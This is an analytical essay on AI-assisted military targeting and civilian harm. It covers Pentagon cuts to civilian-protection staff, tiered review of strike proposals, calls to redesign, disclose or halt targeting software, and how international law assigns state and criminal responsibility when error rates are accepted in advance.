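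The plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army had stopped funding a platform for managing data on civilian harm, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to operate, had lost its leadership and key staff. The watchdog concluded that the department lacked some of the people and capabilities it needed to comply fully with its civilian harm policy, which the law also requires. Some of the delay began earlier, when hiring was slow and senior leaders gave little strategic direction. The Pentagon's policy office replied that it was reviewing the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities.

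The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the watchdog published its findings, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The watchdog had pointed out that the military no longer funded a database that could have helped.

The cuts also reportedly removed specialists from the teams that develop targets before a strike and eliminated the civilian harm office at Joint Special Operations Command, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Luján (2026). Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Such an assistant could sort reports faster than a depleted staff. But if it relied on the same records as the targeting software, it might dismiss a true report because the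 database still listed the school as a barracks.

The Pentagon still counts some civilian deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the Pentagon's official figure for 2025, which excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The watchdog also announced in May that it would evaluate how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, chooses its targets.

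Some defenders of the cuts might argue that the old system was too slow for a major war. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Deptula doubts whether a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against China, although the 2022 plan is, by its own description, scalable. His doubt applies more to review before a strike than to investigation afterwards, because investigators do not delay the attack they are examining and can sample strikes when there are too many to investigate individually.

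New legislation may not fill the gap. The Senate's draft defence bill would create a repository of military AI failures, but Just Security found that none of the Senate's AI bills required an investigation after an AI-assisted strike harmed civilians. A repository limited to technical failures could omit a strike like the one at Minab, where the software may have worked as specified.

A commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus proposes a stricter response, in which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions. This would stop an army from repeating an error while investigators looked for its cause. But the army would lose the system when it might need it most, and an enemy might fabricate evidence to force a suspension. Much would depend on who decided that the evidence was credible and which missions were comparable.

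### Tiered review

Tiered review sorts target proposals by risk. Proposals that involve people, homes or old data are examined slowly, while those for clear military objects far from civilians get a quick check. A reviewer might need only two minutes to confirm from a recent image that a radar in the desert is still there, but would need much longer to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group and who else lives in his house.

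Tiered review can make better use of the same staff. Ten reviewers with 100 hours between them could give each of 1,000 proposals six minutes. If 850 of the proposals were clear military objects and took two minutes each, the reviewers would have nearly 29 minutes for each of the other 150. Even in the quick check, the law requires someone to verify a target such as a radar as far as feasible and to consider any civilians nearby, but both are easier for a radar than for a home.

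Tiered review risks putting a file in the wrong tier. Suppose the software has labelled 15 family homes as weapons depots, and their files are among the 850 in the quick tier. Each of the 15 gets two minutes of review instead of the six it would have had without tiers.

A mistaken target is most likely to get only a quick check if the system that proposes the targets also assigns the tiers. Whatever made it mistake a home for a depot will also make it treat the file as low risk. At Minab, the database described the school as a military facility. A program that assigned tiers by that description could have sent the file for a quick check. A rule requiring slow review of any file with imagery more than 90 days old would probably have flagged it.

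The system's own confidence is also a poor way to choose which outputs people should review. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require staff to send uncertain or anomalous outputs for additional human review. That would help catch errors in those outputs, but not errors to which the system assigns high confidence.

It is safer to assign tiers by facts that do not depend on the software's conclusion, such as the age of the imagery, whether the target is a person, and whether an independent map shows housing nearby. Files with missing information should go to the slow tier. Reviewers should be able to move a file to the slow tier without permission, and auditors should regularly check a random sample of files from the quick tier. Commanders would also have to resist moving files to the quick tier when the slow tier's queue grew too long.

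The Senate bill would sort AI systems, rather than individual targets, into two tiers by how much human judgement they need to limit the risk to civilians and American personnel. One system can propose both a radar in the desert and a home in a city as targets, so a single tier would be either too strict for the radar or too lax for the home.

### Redesign, disclose or halt

Reformers disagree about whether armies should keep using these systems while they work out the safeguards. The essay in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies cannot gain the full benefit of AI's speed under their current form of oversight, so they should redesign it with AI's help. Under its proposal, governments would agree now which judgements must remain human. A second AI system would act as a "red team", continually challenging proposed targets on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, and could find precedents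 that a tired lawyer might miss.

The essay focuses especially on strikes that are lawful but unwise. In British doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser on whether they should. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire. Killing him might be lawful but would almost certainly end the talks, and no algorithm can decide whether killing him is worth that loss.

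The essay's case for urgency rests partly on a figure of 86 seconds per decision in Iran, which does not show how long people spent on each target. The essay acknowledges that checking a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saves, and that software can determine which options a commander sees. It calls these problems design requirements, which is a fair answer only if the army solves them before relying on the system. The red team would also need different data from the targeting software, or it would repeat the software's mistakes.

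Others want the government to disclose more first. In November 2026, the Just Security article *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Legislators had already sought some of this information in March, when more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school at Minab as a target and whether a human had checked it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). In July, Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for work on classified systems without releasing meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse.

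Members of Congress have not always sought details about the military's use of AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, replied "I'm not looking for detail like that" when asked about AI in the Iran war.

The military can legitimately keep some details secret, because an enemy who knew which features the software relied on could imitate or avoid them. But error rates by type of target, the number of refusals and the time spent per file would reveal much less, and the Pentagon could give more sensitive data to committees in private. Disclosure would let outsiders judge whether the other safeguards work, which they now mostly have to take on trust, though it would not stop a bad strike by itself.

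The British advocacy group Article 36, named after the treaty article, goes furthest. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Richard Moyes with Albane Guyot, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until they have agreed international rules. The rules would require states to be open about the systems they use and the harm those systems cause, and would let people refuse the use of their personal data in them. Moyes and Guyot argue that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have already suffered. Human Rights Watch has also called for a moratorium.

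A halt would protect civilians before anyone has measured the error rate. It also puts the burden of proof on the armies, which hold most of the evidence. The best objection is that armies might keep attacking with slower human methods, which also produce mistakes, and nobody has published the data needed to compare the two. The proposal also covers software that recognises tanks or radars, which usually endangers civilians much less than software that scores people. A halt limited to software used to target people and homes would address the worst risks while taking away less military capability.

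A halt would also have no certain end date. The mandate states agreed in November 2026 concerns autonomous weapons, and no comparable negotiation on target-recommendation software is under way. States that use such software would have to stop without knowing when, or whether, rules would be agreed.

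## Who is responsible when errors are accepted in advance

Suppose intelligence staff tell a commander that about one in ten people flagged by their scoring software will be civilians. He approves the score threshold anyway, and 1,000 names go on the list. A reviewer spends 20 seconds on one name, confirms that the target is male and clears the strike. That night an aircrew bombs the man's house, killing him, his wife and two children. He was a plumber who had never belonged to an armed group. He had lived at the same address all year, and a drone could have watched the house for a week.

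The case is invented, although parts of it resemble officers' disputed accounts of Gaza. International law treats the state's responsibility separately from the criminal guilt of the people who acted for it.

### The state

*What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) sets out the general rules of state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy here because armed forces are organs of the state. A court could hold the state responsible without finding any individual guilty or deciding whether the commander, the reviewer or a programmer was most at fault. Blaming the software would not help the state, since members of its forces chose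 to use it.

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer note in *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that a 1907 Hague convention and customary law contain similar rules. "All acts" includes those that break orders, so the state could not escape responsibility by showing that it had ordered reviewers to examine every file thoroughly.

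State responsibility also requires a breach of an obligation. The state had to do everything feasible to verify the target. Watching the house seems feasible, since its location was fixed. If so, the state breached that duty, whatever its officers honestly believed about the plumber.

If the army did watch him for a week, took every other feasible precaution and still made an honest mistake, it met its duty of verification, but lawyers disagree about whether it violated the ban on attacking civilians. On a strict reading, the state violated the ban because the man was a civilian. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, notes that few writers treat a factual mistake as a general excuse for states, and that those who do often give little explanation.

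On the other reading, the state needs no excuse because the ban already allows for reasonable mistakes. The Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 trial judgment against Galić, reproduced in the ICRC's *Trial Chamber, Judgement and Opinion*, supports this reading. The judges understood the rule to forbid attacking a person when it is not reasonable to believe, on the information available, that he is a combatant. This reading also fits better with the drafters' refusal to require attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. An advantage of the strict reading is that the plumber's relatives would be owed compensation either way.

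Enforcement is weak on both readings. Zigane explains that states owe compliance with the fundamental rules of humanitarian law to the whole international community. Any state may therefore demand that another comply, and may take lawful measures such as suspending arms exports or restricting access to military AI. She finds governments reluctant to do this because of alliances and the arms trade.

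A state that supplied the software could share responsibility for an unlawful act if it knew the relevant circumstances and intended its help to facilitate that act. Zigane believes that American aid to Israel meets these conditions. This is disputable because a government may want to support an ally's operations without wanting to help with unlawful ones.

### The mental element

A person is guilty of a war crime only if they had the required state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. Courts have applied two standards for it.

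The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets the stricter standard. Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule applies. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. According to the Case Matrix Network, which publishes legal guides to international crimes, the crime of attacking civilians requires that the attacker intended civilians to be the object of the attack and was aware that they were civilians.

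An honest belief that the target is a fighter therefore defeats the charge, even if the belief is unreasonable (Hathaway and Khan, *“Mistakes” in War*, 2024). The paper also shows that the drafters considered including recklessness but left it out, and that the court has since refused to read it in.

Additional Protocol I uses the wider word "wilfully" for the same crime. The Galić judges adopted the ICRC commentary's explanation that this includes recklessness, in which someone is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, in which someone acts without thinking about the act or its consequences. The tribunal's appeals judges repeated this in the Strugar case in 2008, according to *Attacks on civilians*, a digest from the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor.

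In Galić, the judges also wrote that a prosecutor must show the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victim was a civilian. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, but the judges limited its effect in cases of doubt by requiring the prosecutor to prove that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

Hathaway and Khan argue that recklessness is enough for a war crime under customary law, and that the Rome Statute is stricter only because the International Criminal Court was designed for the gravest crimes. Article 10 of the Statute supports their argument by preserving other rules of international law. *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (2021) questions their reliance mainly on international tribunal decisions, because states have primary responsibility for trying war crimes.

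Hathaway and Khan report another objection, by the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who argues that if recklessness counts as intent, every lawful strike expected to kill bystanders becomes an intentional attack on civilians. They reply that incidental harm is a separate question. Their answer is persuasive in the plumber's case, because he was the target of the bomb and not a bystander.

### Does knowing the error rate amount to intent?

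When the commander approved the threshold, he knew that each person on the list had a 10% chance of being a civilian. He also knew that the list was practically certain to include civilians, about 100 of them.

A prosecutor would focus on the list as a whole. If the army attacked everyone on it, civilians were bound to die in the ordinary course of events, so the commander arguably intended their deaths. The Strugar judgment supports this argument, because the appeals judges held that prosecutors need not prove that the accused intended to attack particular civilians.

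But the crime requires civilians to be the object of the attack, and this commander was trying to kill fighters. He would have been glad if someone had removed the 100 civilians from his list. Knowing that mistakes will happen does not show that he wanted to attack civilians.

Treating such knowledge as intent would also make guilt depend on the size of the campaign. If errors are independent, a commander who orders ten strikes, each with a 10% chance of killing a civilian by mistake, has a 65% chance of killing at least one. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes, each with a 0.5% chance, has a more than 99% chance of doing so. The second commander could be more certain that a civilian would die, despite taking much more care over each target.

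A commander's responsibility changes if he knows that particular people on the target list are civilians, rather than only the list's average error rate. If analysts tell him that 50 of the names belong to hospital staff with no military role, and he orders strikes on them anyway, he intends to attack civilians.

Recklessness fits the original case better, but the commentary's definition is too broad to decide it, because every commander who orders an attack accepts the possibility of a mistake. A court would therefore have to ask whether accepting the risk in that case was unreasonable.

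The defence could argue that a reasonable person may believe a man is a fighter when there is a 90% chance that he is. A prosecutor could answer that nobody with a week to check would reasonably rely on the score alone. In Galić, the appeals judges said that attacking anything that moves in a residential building, before determining whether it is a civilian or a combatant, is a paradigm of failing to distinguish between them. A score is better evidence than movement, but the reviewer in the plumber's case also cleared the strike without really examining whether the plumber was a civilian.

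A commander is probably reckless if he knows the error rate, could reduce it with little military disadvantage and chooses not to. If he orders every feasible check and the checks still miss one civilian in 1,000, he has neither intent nor recklessness. These are predictions, because the Galić and Strugar cases concerned sniping and shelling, where no one had measured an error rate in advance.

### The family in the house

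The deaths of the plumber's wife and children raise the possibility of another crime, launching a disproportionate attack. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that the accused knew the incidental harm would be clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. Additional Protocol I also refers to an attack launched "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive harm. According to Hathaway and Khan, the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing also accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state.

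The death of a plumber mistaken for a fighter doesn't count as incidental harm, because he was the target. A commander therefore cannot defend killing misidentified people by weighing their number against the value of the fighters on the list.

The commander should still take the error rate into account when estimating the military advantage of a strike. If there is a 10% chance that the target is a civilian, the expected advantage is nine-tenths of what it would be for a confirmed fighter. That reduction will seldom make an otherwise proportionate strike clearly excessive. A charge of launching a clearly excessive attack is more likely to succeed if the supposed fighter had little military value, especially if officers treated a casualty cut-off as permission to strike.

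### The reviewer

The reviewer would probably be acquitted under the Rome Statute if he honestly thought the plumber was a fighter. Under the "wilful" standard, he may have been reckless if he knew the error rate, had access to drone video and did not bother to look. But if nobody had told him the error rate and his orders allowed 20 seconds per name, he was negligent at most.

This standard can favour reviewers who don't consider the risk of error. A reviewer who worries that the target may be a civilian but approves the strike anyway has accepted that risk, while one who clicks through the list without considering it may only have been negligent, even though his checking was no better.

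An army can discipline people without prosecuting them. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. Hathaway and Khan recount that the military disciplined 16 service members but found no war crime, because none of them knew they were striking a medical facility. Alex Whiting, a legal scholar they cite, thought a war crime was possible under a recklessness standard. He thought the clearest case would be a commander who had time to reflect but did not care whether his targets were military or civilian. This description fits the commander who approved the threshold better than the reviewer whom that commander rushed.

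### Command responsibility

A commander may also be criminally liable for his subordinates' crimes under the doctrine of command responsibility. He is liable if he had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, which is a lower standard than the crimes themselves require.

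The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the reviewer was careless but honestly believed the plumber was a fighter, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The more a commander reduces review to a routine, the harder it may become to show that any reviewer had a guilty mind.

Command responsibility is more useful if some reviewers are themselves reckless. If the commander receives reports that they are approving names they suspect belong to civilians, and he does nothing, he could be liable for their later crimes even if he never ordered them. A direct charge of wilfully attacking civilians better fits his own decision to approve the threshold.

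### Digital subordinates and co-perpetrators

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt existing doctrines to targeting software. They would treat a decision-support system as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to make sure that it was properly designed and tested, monitor it and stop it from causing violations. They could be criminally liable if they should have known that it would lead to unlawful attacks. Developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders too, because each controls part of what the system does.

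Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contribute to its unlawful results could be accessories. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 for his part in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He did not carry out the killings himself, but he supplied weapons to the group that did. They think this approach would discourage people from staying ignorant about their systems.

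They reject strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault, because international criminal law has traditionally required moral blame. Strict liability would also require a new treaty and changes to the Rome Statute, and they fear that reopening negotiations could weaken existing protections.

Scharf and Bazzy's first proposal does not solve the problem that there is no underlying crime. They accept that software has no agency or intent, so a digital subordinate cannot commit a war crime for which its commander could be liable. Treating a developer as a commander is also difficult, since the developer may have no control over the system once the army has it.

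The Katanga case gives their other proposal limited support. The court convicted Katanga under an article that requires a group with a common criminal purpose, and a contributor who wants to further that purpose or knows that the group intends to commit the crime. A targeting unit trying to kill fighters may not have such a purpose. Hathaway and Khan also cite the Katanga judgment among the decisions that exclude recklessness from Article 30.

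Scharf and Bazzy can reply that judges have adapted old doctrines before and the alternative may be to punish nobody. But the Galić judges stressed that courts must interpret criminal laws strictly, so that people can know in advance what is criminal. Adding a "should have known" standard to accessory liability would be a large change for judges to make without new legislation.

### Many hands or a few signatures

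Critics of mass targeting often argue that it leaves no one responsible for errors. A programmer chooses the training data, an analyst estimates the error rate, a commander approves the threshold, a reviewer signs off on the name, and an aircrew drops the bomb. Scharf and Bazzy call this the "problem of many hands", in which no one seems to have contributed enough to deserve the blame.

Wiese and Langer deny that there is a responsibility gap. They find human decisions at the programming stage, at command level and in the review of each target, and argue that giving up control may itself violate humanitarian law. The programming decisions can matter a great deal. According to +972 Magazine, Lavender's developers included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in its training data. Wiese and Langer's argument supports holding the state responsible, because the state answers for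 all these members of its forces. It is weaker as a basis for criminal liability, because several people can each be careless without any of them being reckless.

The opposite claim is that aggregate decisions concentrate responsibility on the few people who make them. Prosecutors have to reconstruct 100 states of mind if 100 officers each misjudge one man, but a commander who approves a threshold that puts 100 civilians on a list may have signed a document showing the expected error rate and the alternatives his staff offered. Such a document would help prove what he knew, which is often hard to do.

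This claim is stronger in the plumber's case if investigators can obtain the document. Responsibility becomes harder to establish among the reviewers but easier for the commander. The document allows a court to consider the decision that put all 100 civilians at risk, though it does not settle whether the commander's knowledge amounted to recklessness.

Punishing the commander who set the threshold might not prevent the next mistake. Hathaway and Khan argue that wider criminal liability will not reduce errors that come from faulty systems, and they would put more emphasis on the state's duty to correct them. They also observe that investigators assess possible war crimes one incident at a time, which leaves no means of addressing a pattern. A prosecution over the threshold itself could partly overcome that limit, though it would still concern one commander's decision.

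Commanders could decide not to measure error rates for fear of such a prosecution. That might protect a commander under the "wilful" standard unless prosecutors could show that he suspected the rate was high. It would not protect the state if measuring the rate was a feasible precaution.
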